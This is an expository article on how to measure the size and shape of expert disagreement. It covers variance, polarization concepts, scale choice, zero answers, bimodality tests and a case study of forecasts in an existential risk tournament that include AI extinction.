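# Measuring the size and structure of disagreement among experts

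## What it means for experts to disagree, and how answers are recorded

Expert disagreement is the difference between experts' answers to the same question. Researchers study it mostly when someone has to make a decision even though the evidence does not settle a question such as how far the sea will rise, how dangerous a chemical is, or how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They put the question to a panel or survey a whole field, then summarize the answers with an average and a measure of spread, which is how far apart the answers are.

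Two surveys can produce the same average and the same spread even though the experts divide in different ways. In one field, most people may hold a middling view, with a few outliers on either side. Another field may consist of two camps with nobody between them, or of a large majority and a few dissenters with very different views. The difference matters to anyone who must act on the answers, because a compromise figure describes the first field fairly well but describes nobody in a field with two camps. Most of the tools for distinguishing these cases come from sociology and political science, where researchers built them to find out whether the public had polarized, so much of the vocabulary is about voters.

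### What a survey records

The form of an answer limits what anyone can learn from it. Researchers may ask for a point estimate, a single best guess at a quantity such as a year or a price, or for the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that an event will happen. They may offer a rating scale with ordered options, the best known being the five-step Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They may also ask for a whole distribution, the most demanding format, in which the expert divides 100 percent among all the possible outcomes. The width of that distribution shows how unsure that one expert is, not how much experts disagree with each other.

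Small choices in the design of a rating scale affect the data. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of how researchers model and measure opinions, that a scale from 1 to 10 has no middle option, but many respondents treat 5 as one. Their neutral answers then look like a slight lean towards the lower end. Starnini and colleagues also distinguish the opinion a person states from the one they privately hold. People may exaggerate when bargaining and soften their views when they feel pressure to conform, which is a decent reason to keep expert surveys anonymous.

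A harder problem with ratings is that averaging the coded numbers assumes the step from "disagree" to "neutral" is as long as the step from "neutral" to "agree", and nobody knows whether it is. This assumption mattered in a long argument about whether American public opinion had become more polarized. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, examined 20 years of answers to two large national surveys and found little evidence of polarization, except on abortion and in the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Evans (2003), in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, added newer data and again found little sign of a general trend. *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization* (2001) challenged the abortion result, objecting that the earlier work had treated ordered or even unordered categories as evenly spaced numbers. It reanalysed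 one of the abortion questions with methods designed for ordered categories, and most of the apparent rise in polarization between 1972 and 1994 was no longer supported. Percentages avoid this objection, since 30 is as far from 50 as 50 is from 70, at least in percentage points.

Some researchers score "don't know" answers at the midpoint of the scale. In a January 1996 draft of their paper, DiMaggio and colleagues left those answers out, on the grounds that ignorance of a subject does not make a person moderate. The choice can make a large difference for a small expert panel. If five experts answer 30 percent, five answer 70 percent and two don't know, scoring the last two at 50 percent makes it look as if a small group holds a middle view, when no expert gave that answer.

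### The basic statistics

A handful of standard quantities recur in almost every report of a survey.

- The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers.
- The median is the middle answer once they stand in order. With an even number of answers it is the point halfway between the two middle ones.
- The quartiles cut the ordered answers into four parts of equal size. A quarter of the answers lie at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter at or above the upper one.
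- The interquartile range is the upper quartile minus the lower quartile, so it gives the width of the middle half of the answers.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For answers x₁ to xₙ with mean m, it is [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / n.
- The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings the figure back to the units of the answers.

DiMaggio and colleagues describe the variance as the extent to which two randomly chosen respondents are likely to differ. More precisely, the average squared gap between two answers drawn at random (allowing the same one to be drawn twice) is twice the variance.

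### Three panels with the same mean and variance

Three invented panels show how little these quantities pin down. Each has ten experts, and each expert gives a probability in percent.

| Panel | Answers | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 30, six of 50, 70, 90 | (10 + 30 + 300 + 70 + 90) / 10 = 50 | (1,600 + 400 + 0 + 400 + 1,600) / 10 = 400 |
| B | five of 30, five of 70 | (150 + 350) / 10 = 50 | (5 × 400 + 5 × 400) / 10 = 400 |
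| C | two of 10, eight of 60 | (20 + 480) / 10 = 50 | (2 × 1,600 + 8 × 100) / 10 = 400 |

All three panels have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Statisticians who treat a panel as a sample from a larger population divide by nine instead of ten, which gives each panel a variance of about 444, so the three have equal spread under either convention.

Panel A has a large group in the centre and a few people spread evenly on both sides. Panel B is split into two equal camps, with full agreement within each and no one in between. Panel C has a majority at 60 and two dissenters far below. The variances are equal because squaring lets a few answers far from the mean count as much as many closer ones. Four people account for all the variance in Panel A, while everyone in Panel B contributes equally. In Panel C, the two dissenters account for 3,200 of the 4,000 squared points.

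Other statistics do tell the panels apart, though they don't agree on the ranking.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Highest minus lowest answer | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Average distance from the mean | 12 | 20 | 16 |

The interquartile range is zero in Panels A and C because the middle half of each panel's answers are identical. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that both panels were unanimous. The last two rows rank the panels in opposite orders. Panel A has the widest gap between its extremes but the smallest typical distance from the mean, and either could reasonably be called "spread".

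If the organisers had asked only whether the event was more likely than not, they would have missed most of this. Panel B would have split five to five and Panel C eight to two, while six members of Panel A would have been unable to answer. The share of yes answers fully describes the distribution of answers to a yes-or-no question. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a share p of yes answers gives a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the mean determines the spread.

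### The features of disagreement

A description of disagreement can cover the spread of the answers, their skew, the number of peaks, the size of each group, the distance between groups, the similarity within groups, and whether the same people side together on many questions. Two works did the most to distinguish these properties. DiMaggio and colleagues named four principles: dispersion, bimodality (two peaks), constraint (opinions on different issues go together) and consolidation (opinions go together with social identity). They chose these because they expected each to make political conflict more likely, though they acknowledged that these expectations were untested intuitions. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) made finer distinctions in *Understanding Polarization* and found nine senses of "polarization" in use for answers to a single question.

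Several of the nine senses measure spread, including the distance between the highest and lowest answers, the average distance from the mean, and coverage, which is how much of the scale the answers occupy. Bramson and his co-authors have interpreted coverage in opposite ways. *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016), which gives formulas for all nine senses, counted more occupied positions as more polarization, because variety stands in the way of convergence. Bramson and colleagues (2017) counted more empty positions as more polarization, because they pictured polarized factions as narrow and tightly packed. On a scale with steps of ten points, Panel A occupies five positions and Panels B and C occupy two each, so Panel A is the most polarized of the three under the 2016 rule and the least under the 2017 rule. Both readings are defensible,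 which is a good reason to report the feature itself without calling it "polarized".

The list of nine omits skew, which matters a great deal for expert probabilities. An answer distribution is skewed when it has a long tail on one side, which pulls the mean away from the median and towards the tail. Panel C has its tail on the low side, with a mean of 50 and a median of 60, and none of its members answered 50. But skew cannot distinguish Panel A from Panel B, because both are symmetrical. DiMaggio and colleagues likewise object that a measure of skew gives the same result for an ordinary bell-shaped distribution and for a polarized one that balances around the centre.

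A peak is a value around which answers are more common than at the values on either side. Panels B and C have two each. Panel A has one if the answers are grouped into bins 20 points wide, but on a scale with steps of ten, every lone answer at 10, 30, 70 or 90 also counts as a peak, with an empty position next to it. Real surveys have the same problem. Bramson and colleagues applied their 2016 formulas to a question in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, that asks people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Dispersion rose slowly between 1984 and 2012, but the number of groups, which they counted from the peaks and valleys, jumped in 1996. It jumped because the share calling themselves conservative rose from 16.3 to 18.4 percent and overtook the share calling themselves slightly conservative, which was 16.7 percent.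 About half of that rise could have come from people moving inwards from the extreme position. A shift of two percentage points had produced a new "group", although the country probably changed little that year.

Counting peaks can also lead researchers to consider only one peak or two. Downey and Huffman (2001), in *Attitudinal Polarization and Trimodal Distributions*, argue that a distribution with three peaks doesn't fit anywhere on a scale from one peak to two. An expert field with optimists, pessimists and a sizable middle group would have three peaks.

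The number of groups means little without their sizes. Adams, White and Araujo (2022), in *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation*, give the example of a population that splits into many clusters, one of which contains 85 percent of the people. The number of clusters suggests fragmentation even though their sizes suggest consensus. Panels B and C each have two groups, but one is split five to five and the other eight to two. Group sizes also don't settle which of two populations agrees more. Starnini and colleagues compare two votes with the options no, neutral and yes. In the first, 85 percent vote no and 15 percent yes. In the second, 80 percent are neutral and 10 percent stand on each side. The first vote has the larger majority, but people are closer together on average in the second, so which shows the greater consensus depends on the criterion chosen.

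Distance between groups and similarity within them are easy to confuse because an increase in either makes the groups look more sharply divided. Bramson and colleagues illustrate the difference with the US Congress. In the Nixon and Ford years, Republicans and Democrats each voted with their party about 65 percent of the time. Between 2001 and 2004, the figures were 90 percent for Republicans and 85 percent for Democrats. Bramson and colleagues interpret this as members of each party voting more alike, while the parties' positions changed little. Variance can move in the wrong direction when similarity within groups changes. Suppose the five experts at 30 in Panel B had instead answered 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, and the five at 70 had answered 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The group averages would still be 40 points apart, but the answers within each group would vary more, and the nearest members of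 the two groups would be only 20 points apart. Most people would call that a milder division, but the variance would rise from 400 to 450.

All of this assumes that the experts have already been sorted into groups. Researchers can define the groups from the answers, by splitting the distribution at the valleys between peaks, or from outside information such as employer or discipline. The two methods can give different results on the same data. Starnini and colleagues show with simple diagrams that a single smooth peak can be the sum of two groups with different views, and that two peaks can come from two externally defined groups that are each split in the same way. Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, defines polarization as a property of the relations between groups. Under that definition, the distribution of answers alone could not show whether a field is polarized.

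Bramson and colleagues claim that their nine senses are independent in pairs, meaning that for any two of them, one can build an example where the first rises while the second stays the same or falls. The senses are not completely independent, because holding one feature fixed may tie two others together. But they are independent enough to make the popular term "bimodality" risky, since it combines the number of groups with how far apart and how clearly separate they are. Looking at the same series, one author can report that bimodality is rising because the groups have moved apart, while another reports that it is falling because the middle has filled up. According to Starnini and colleagues, scholars agree that polarization is lowest when everyone holds the same position and highest when two equal, internally united groups are at opposite ends of the scale. They have no agreed way to rank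 the distributions in between. One sensible dividing line, according to the review, is the standard deviation of answers spread evenly over the whole scale, about 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100. All three panels fall below it, so this line puts even Panel B, with its two camps and empty centre, on the side of consensus.

Measuring the last feature requires more than one question. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a population in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks the side by tossing a coin. Opinion on each issue is as divided as possible, but no lasting factions could form, because allies on one issue would be opponents on the next. They expect such a society to have gridlock rather than civil strife. The same distinction applies to experts. Suppose Panel B answers a second question and again splits into five answers of 30 and five of 70. If the same people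 give the five low answers both times, the panel may well contain two schools of thought. If three of those people stay low and two go high, an expert's first answer is a poor guide to the second, and the split on each question probably has its own causes. A chart of either question looks the same in both cases, so an analyst needs records that keep each person's answers together to tell them apart.

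## How the choice of scale changes the measured spread

Moving from 1 to 2 percent doubles an expert's stated risk, while moving from 50 to 51 percent barely changes it, even though both are shifts of one percentage point. Analysts who want a measure of disagreement to reflect this first convert the answers to another scale. The choice of scale can reverse which of two panels appears more divided, or change the number of peaks in the distribution of answers. It matters most for very small probabilities, which include many forecasts of human extinction.

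### Points, ratios and log odds

The simplest way to compare two probabilities is to subtract one from the other, which gives a difference in percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio. Analysts usually work with the logarithms of ratios, because a logarithm turns a ratio into a difference. On a base-ten scale, 0.1 percent and 10 percent are two powers of ten apart, and so are 1 percent and 100 percent.

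The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds, usually the natural logarithm. They are zero at a probability of 50 percent, negative below it and positive above it, and have no limit in either direction.

| Pair of answers | Difference in points | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
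|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 percent | 1 | 2.00 | (2/98) / (1/99) = 2.02 |
| 50 and 51 percent | 1 | 1.02 | (51/49) / (50/50) = 1.04 |
| 98 and 99 percent | 1 | 1.01 | (99/1) / (98/2) = 2.02 |

Ratios and log odds give nearly the same spread for small probabilities, because 1 − p is then close to 1, but they differ for probabilities near 1. The ratio of 99 to 98 percent is close to 1, yet going from 98 to 99 percent halves the chance that the event fails to happen, and the odds ratio is the same as between 1 and 2 percent. Log odds therefore give the same distance whether the question is about an event or its opposite, while ratios do not.

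The three invented panels, which have equal variance in percentage points, come apart on the other scales.

| Standard deviation in | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Powers of ten | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Log odds | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.04 |

Panel C has the widest spread in powers of ten because its two dissenters answered 10 percent, a sixth of the majority's 60 percent. In log odds, Panel A has the widest spread by a small margin because it has answers near both ends of the scale. If the organisers had asked Panel C for the probability that the event would *not* happen, two answers would have been 90 percent and eight would have been 40 percent. The spread in powers of ten would have dropped from 0.31 to 0.14, although nobody's opinion had changed. The spread in points and in log odds would have stayed the same.

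### Matching the scale to the purpose

Percentage points are the right unit for anyone concerned with expected losses, such as an insurer or a finance ministry. If an accident would cost a billion dollars, each additional point of probability adds ten million dollars to the expected cost, whether the probability goes from 1 to 2 percent or from 50 to 51.

Many decisions depend on whether a probability exceeds some threshold, and no general measure of spread shows whether experts fall on the same side of it. Suppose a measure costing one million dollars would prevent the billion-dollar accident with certainty. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the probability of the accident exceeds 0.1 percent. Two experts at 0.05 and 0.2 percent would give opposite advice even though they are only 0.15 percentage points apart, while two experts at 5 and 50 percent would both recommend the purchase.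 An analyst who knows the threshold should therefore count the answers on each side of it.

Log odds suit questions about evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the same evidence moves everyone who accepts that likelihood ratio by the same distance. With a likelihood ratio of 2, an expert at 1 percent goes to 1.98 percent and an expert at 50 percent goes to 66.7 percent. The second moves about 17 times as far in percentage points, but both move the same distance in log odds. The gap in log odds between two experts therefore shows how strong the evidence would have to be to bring one of them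 to the other's position.

Plain ratios are convenient when something changes a risk proportionally. A safety measure that halves a probability lowers every answer by 0.3 powers of ten, wherever it started. Plain ratios also suit a probability that an expert calculates by multiplying the chances of several steps. Disagreements about the steps add up on a logarithmic scale, so a few moderate ones can produce final answers a thousandfold apart.

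### Peaks that depend on the scale

A peak is a part of the scale with more experts per unit than the parts around it. Stretching one part of the scale spreads out the answers there, so a peak can vanish or a new one can form. For example, if eight experts answer 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003, 1, 2, 2 and 3 percent, a chart with bars five percentage points wide puts all eight in the lowest bar. A chart with a scale in powers of ten shows two groups of four, a thousandfold apart.

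For a smooth distribution, the change-of-variable formula gives the exact effect. Write y = ln(p/(1 − p)) for the log odds, and let f(y) be the density of answers on that scale, meaning the share of experts per unit. The density on the probability scale is

g(p) = f(y) × |dy/dp| = f(y) / [p(1 − p)].

A small change in a probability p changes its log odds by about 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much. This factor is 4 at 50 percent and about 101 at 1 percent, so converting log odds back to percentages squeezes answers near 0 and 100 together.

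In the logit-normal case, the log odds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let its mean be zero and its variance σ². Taking the logarithm of g(p) and setting its slope to zero gives the condition

y = σ²(2p − 1), which is the same as y = σ² tanh(y/2).

One solution is always y = 0, which corresponds to 50 percent. The curve on the right-hand side passes through that point with slope σ²/2 and then flattens out. If that slope is at most 1, the curve never meets the line y again, and the distribution has a single peak in the middle. If σ² exceeds 2, the curve starts out steeper than the line and crosses it once more on each side, so the distribution has a valley in the middle and a peak on either side.

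This can happen even when opinions in a field are not extreme. At the threshold, the middle two thirds or so of the experts give answers between about 20 and 80 percent. With a variance of 4, the peaks are at roughly 2 and 98 percent, and the density there is nearly twice the density at 50 percent. An analyst would report two opposed camps after plotting these answers as percentages, but a single broad group after plotting them as log odds. Switching to log odds can also create a peak. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent have no peak when plotted as percentages, but they form a single peak centred on zero when plotted as log odds.

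Both charts are correct, so a claim about peaks is incomplete unless the scale is stated. Formal tests for the number of peaks also depend on the scale. Gaps depend on it less, because if no expert answers between 5 and 40 percent, that range is empty on every scale that keeps the answers in order, although it may look wide on one and narrow on another. An empty range is therefore stronger evidence of separate camps than a shallow dip.

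### Answers of exactly zero

Zero has no logarithm, and its log odds are minus infinity, so a few answers of zero can make a calculation fail even if it works on all the other answers. An answer of 100 percent causes the same problem in log odds, where it becomes plus infinity.

If four of five experts answer 10 percent and the fifth answers zero, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points. Zero has no logarithm, so to calculate the standard deviation in powers of ten, the analyst has to replace it with a small positive number. If the replacement is 0.1 percent, four of the logarithms are −1 and the fifth is −3, their mean is −1.4, and the standard deviation is √[(4 × 0.4² + 1.6²)/5] = 0.8. If the replacement is one in a quadrillion, the fifth logarithm is −15, the mean is −3.8, and the standard deviation is √[(4 × 2.8² + 11.2²)/5] = 5.6. In this example the standard deviation is always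 0.4 times the distance, in powers of ten, between the replacement and the other answers, so the analyst can make it as large as they like by choosing a smaller replacement.

Dropping the zero removes the one person who disagreed, leaving four identical answers and a standard deviation of 0. Dropping zeros always removes answers from the low end, so it raises the typical answer and usually understates the spread. Adding a small constant to every answer before taking logarithms amounts to replacing the zeros, because the size of the constant determines the result.

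Quantiles, such as the median and the quartiles, avoid most of the problem because they depend on the order of the answers, and a zero ranks lowest whatever small number it stands for. As long as clearly fewer than a quarter of the answers are zero, the interquartile range in powers of ten does not depend on the number substituted for zero. Quantiles also convert directly between scales, so the log odds of the median answer are the median of the log odds. With an even number of answers this holds only roughly, because the median is then taken halfway between the two middle answers, and the halfway point depends on the scale. Halfway between 0.1 and 10 percent is 5.05 percent in percentage points and 1 percent in powers of ten.

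As in Panels A and C, the drawback is that the interquartile range for the five experts above is zero under every treatment, just as if the dissenter had been dropped. The most informative report would give the share of zeros separately, then quantiles for all the answers. It would include a standard deviation of the logarithms only if it also explained how the zeros were handled.

Some people who answer zero may think the event is impossible, while others may have rounded down a tiny number. A form that asks for percentages with few decimal places encourages this rounding.

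### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

All of these choices matter for the most detailed set of expert forecasts on human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields, and superforecasters, who had made accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments but usually had no special knowledge of these subjects. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a piece the institute wrote with Bridget Williams. A summary it wrote with Rose Hadshar swaps the two totals, which must be a mistake, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

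*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes the tournament's forecasts as its standard for the risk of biological catastrophes. It describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and then debated in teams that combined the two. The institute rewarded persuasive written arguments as well as accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for the distant dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more the closer they came.

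For one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median answers are from Hadshar, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| By the year | 88 superforecasters | 29 AI experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
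| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 |

Whether the two groups disagreed more about the near future or the distant future depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap grows more than a hundredfold between 2030 and 2100. As a ratio, it shrinks from 200 to 8, and the odds ratios are almost the same as the ratios of probabilities. Points are the better scale for weighing expected deaths. With a population of eight billion, the gap comes to about 1.6 million expected deaths for 2030 and 210 million for 2100. Ratios are better for measuring how differently the groups read the evidence, and by that measure they disagreed most about 2030. The same reversal appears in their forecasts of a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The gap between the medians grows from 0.34 to 9.87 points, while the ratio falls from 35 to under 6.

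The choice of scale also affects explanations of the disagreement. Superforecasters tended to expect advanced AI later than experts did, which may be the main reason they saw less danger. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered this follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent for superforecasters and from 2 to 6 percent for experts. The gap grew from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points, which suggests that different timelines had been hiding some of the disagreement, but the ratio fell from about 9 to 6, which suggests that they had caused some of it. In log odds, the scale suited to comparing beliefs, the gap narrowed modestly, so most of the disagreement probably has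 other causes. The comparison is rough because the follow-up survey defined extinction differently from the tournament and only 23 experts answered it.

The differences within each group are much larger than the gap between the medians, which is about 0.9 powers of ten for 2100. In the tournament's public data, the highest superforecaster answer for that date is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, a range of eleven powers of ten. All but two of the AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty, spread fairly evenly across about three powers of ten. The answers from 15 specialists in existential risk in general span only one or two powers of ten. Some of this contrast comes from group size, since 88 people are more likely than 15 to include someone with a very unusual view.

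Within groups, too, disagreement measured in powers of ten is larger for nearer dates. The AI experts' answers for 2030 span about ten powers of ten, and the superforecasters' interquartile range is wider for 2030 than for 2100. This may be because extinction by 2030 requires several unlikely things to happen quickly, and small disagreements about each multiply.

Percentage points are a poor scale for measuring the spread of answers like these. The tournament report gives a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points for the superforecasters' answers for 2030, although their median was one in a million. The highest answer at the first stage was 21.9 percent. That forecast alone would have produced a standard deviation of 2.3 points if the other 87 people had all answered zero, so the reported figure mostly reflects the answers of one or a few people.

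*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reanalyses the raw data, pooling all the participants who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Of their 163 answers, 7 were exactly zero, and 6 of those came from superforecasters. The reanalysis calls such answers unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically small number. It excludes the zeros from its averages and percentiles, and the 95th percentile of the remaining answers is 489,000 times the 5th.

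That ratio compares risks per year, which the reanalysis gets by converting each answer p for the whole period into 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78), where 78 is the number of years from 2023 to 2100. This divides tiny risks by about 78, but it turns an answer of 92 percent into 3.19 percent a year, dividing it by only 29. The conversion is therefore a further change of scale that stretches the upper end. Converted back to the whole period, the 5th percentile is about one in a million and the 95th about 37 percent, a ratio of about 390,000. Both ratios are more than five and a half powers of ten. Leaving out the zeros also raises the lower mark, because the 5th percentile of the positive answers is roughly the 9th percentile of all 163.

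Replacing the zeros with a small positive number would have been riskier than dropping them, because the standard deviation depends heavily on the number chosen. Suppose the other 82 superforecasters had all answered 0.38 percent. Replacing the six zeros with one in a quadrillion would still give the group a standard deviation of about 3.2 powers of ten, while replacing them with one in 100 billion, about the lowest positive answer anyone gave, would give 2.2. The quartiles would be the same either way. For data like these, it is safer to report the quartiles in powers of ten, along with the number of zeros, than any standard deviation.

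Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Whether a change is material also depends on the scale. A superforecaster who went from 0.4 to 0.8 percent would have moved by less than half a percentage point but doubled their estimate of the risk.

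Later events have not settled which group to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially. This is some evidence against the superforecasters' long timelines, but they could have misjudged AI test scores and still be right about extinction.

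The two groups' stated probabilities of extinction differed eightfold, but they agreed on which risk should get the most resources. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

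## Testing whether answers form one peak or several

Almost any chart of survey answers has several bumps, because the number of respondents is limited and many of them choose round numbers. Before describing a field as divided into camps, an analyst should check whether the bumps are larger than sampling and rounding would produce if the answers had a single underlying peak. Most statistical tests for this work best on hundreds of precise measurements, but an expert panel usually supplies a few dozen rounded guesses.

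### Two groups can form one peak

A distribution is single-peaked, or unimodal, if its density never falls before some point and never rises after it. The peak may lie at the end of the scale. It may also be flat, so an even spread from 0 to 100 percent is unimodal.

A field can consist of two groups and still produce answers with only one peak. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the answers in each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The combined distribution has two peaks only if the group means are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a normal curve bends downwards, like the top of a hill, within one standard deviation of its mean, and bends upwards further out. If the means are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend downwards at the point halfway between them, so their sum has a peak there. If the means are further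 apart, both curves bend upwards at that point, so their sum has a dip there.

If two groups of equal size have normally distributed answers averaging 40 and 60 percent, their combined answers form a single peak at 50 percent when each group's standard deviation is 12 points, but two peaks when it is 8 points. Groups of unequal size have to be further apart to form two peaks, because the tail of the larger group can hide the smaller one. With equal standard deviations, the averages must be at least about 3.0 standard deviations apart for an 80–20 split and 3.3 for a 90–10 split.

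Ashman, Bird and Zepf (1994), in *Detecting Bimodality in Astronomical Datasets*, measured separation as the difference between the means divided by the common standard deviation. The version for groups with different standard deviations is known as Ashman's D:

D = √2 × |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. A value above 2 indicates a clean separation, although this matches the two-peak condition exactly only for normal groups of equal size and width. Take the milder version of Panel B from earlier, with answers from 20 to 40 in one group and from 60 to 80 in the other. The means are 40 points apart and each standard deviation is about 7.1, so D is 5.7.

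The reliability of D depends on how the answers are divided into groups. Cutting a single normal distribution in half at its mean produces two groups with a D of about 2.6, which passes the threshold even though the split is artificial. An analyst should take the means and standard deviations from a fitted mixture model, which lets the groups overlap, or from groups defined by outside information.

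Ashman and colleagues also tested for two groups directly. Their program fits one normal distribution to the data, then two, and measures how much better the second fit is. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least that large if the data came from one normal distribution, and researchers usually reject that hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. In simulations with 500 data points and two groups whose means were only 1.75 standard deviations apart, the typical p-value was below 0.05 even though the true distribution had one peak, so the method can detect groups that don't form separate peaks.

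Some tests check whether two normal curves fit the data better than one. This suits astronomy, where there are physical reasons to expect, for example, that the speeds of galaxies in a settled cluster follow a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect this of expert opinions. Two normal curves may also fit a flat or skewed distribution better than one does, so a good two-group fit is weak evidence that a field contains two schools of thought.

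Ashman and colleagues found that the method is also unreliable with fewer than 50 data points. When they applied it to the colours of 60 star clusters around a galaxy, the p-value was 0.093. It fell to 0.004 after they removed the two bluest clusters, which might have been unusually young. Two people could change the result just as much in a survey of 60 experts.

### The bimodality coefficient

Sarle's bimodality coefficient needs no fitted groups. It combines skewness, g, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, with kurtosis, κ, which is the average fourth power of the deviation divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, higher when a few answers lie very far out, and lower when answers gather on both sides of an empty centre. For large samples, the coefficient is

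BC = (g² + 1) / κ.

An even spread has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8, which gives 1/1.8 = 5/9, or about 0.556. Users treat values above this benchmark as a sign of two peaks. A normal distribution scores 1/3 and the maximum is 1.

*Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) explains the finite-sample formula for the bimodality coefficient. The formula uses bias-corrected skewness and excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), and its denominator is the excess kurtosis plus 3(n − 1)²/[(n − 2)(n − 3)], where n is the number of answers. These corrections make a large difference for a panel of ten.

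| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Kurtosis | 3.4 | 1 | 3.25 |
| BC, large-sample formula | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| BC, finite-sample formula | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The large-sample formula gives the maximum score of 1 to any set of answers with exactly two distinct values, whatever the size of the groups or the distance between them. An even split therefore scores the same as a majority with two dissenters, and groups at 0 and 100 score the same as groups at 49 and 51. The finite-sample formula is arguably worse here, since it scores Panel C well above Panel B, which barely passes the benchmark. Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, object to the coefficient as a measure of polarization because it depends on the sample size and can give the same value to two distributions when one is much more spread out.

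Skew is the worst problem for expert probabilities, because the coefficient rises with the square of the skewness. The gamma distribution is a standard model for positive quantities with a long upper tail. With a shape parameter of 0.3, its density falls steadily as values increase from zero, so it has no second peak. Its squared skewness is 4/0.3 = 13.3 and its kurtosis is 3 + 6/0.3 = 23, so its coefficient is 14.3/23 = 0.62. Every gamma distribution with a shape parameter below 1 exceeds the benchmark. Pfister and colleagues constructed a similar example with 100 values, in which a skewed distribution with one peak scored higher than an otherwise similar distribution with two.

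A single outlier can have the same effect. In the earlier simplification of the extinction tournament's forecasts for 2030, one superforecaster answers 21.9 percent and the other 87 answer zero. The coefficient is 0.98, which a reader could mistake for proof of two camps.

The coefficient can also miss real divisions. If 20 percent of a field answers 20, 60 percent answers 50 and 20 percent answers 80, the field has three camps with nobody between them, but the coefficient is only 0.4.

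Some researchers nevertheless treat a coefficient above 5/9 as sufficient evidence that a distribution is bimodal. Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno (2024), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, simulated opinions on social media and obtained average coefficients of 0.892 and 0.623 for models fitted to two Twitter datasets. They concluded that both distributions were bimodal and the opinions therefore polarized. They may be right, but the single-peaked gamma distribution above also has a coefficient of 0.623. *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* used the coefficient to class the symptoms of 66 percent of 178 patients as bimodal, but noted that skewed distributions also had high scores.

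The coefficient has no known probability distribution, so it cannot support a proper significance test, according to Pfister and colleagues. It is mainly useful as a quick prompt to look at the chart.

### Hartigan's dip test

The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985, measures how far the answers are from the nearest single-peaked distribution.

1. Draw the cumulative curve of the answers, Fₙ(x), which gives the share of answers at or below each value x.
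2. Consider every possible single-peaked distribution. Its cumulative curve F gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.
3. For each of these curves, find the largest vertical gap between it and Fₙ. The dip is the smallest such gap that any single-peaked curve can achieve.
4. Draw many random samples of the same size from an even spread, which is unimodal, and calculate the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these samples with a dip at least as large as the observed one.

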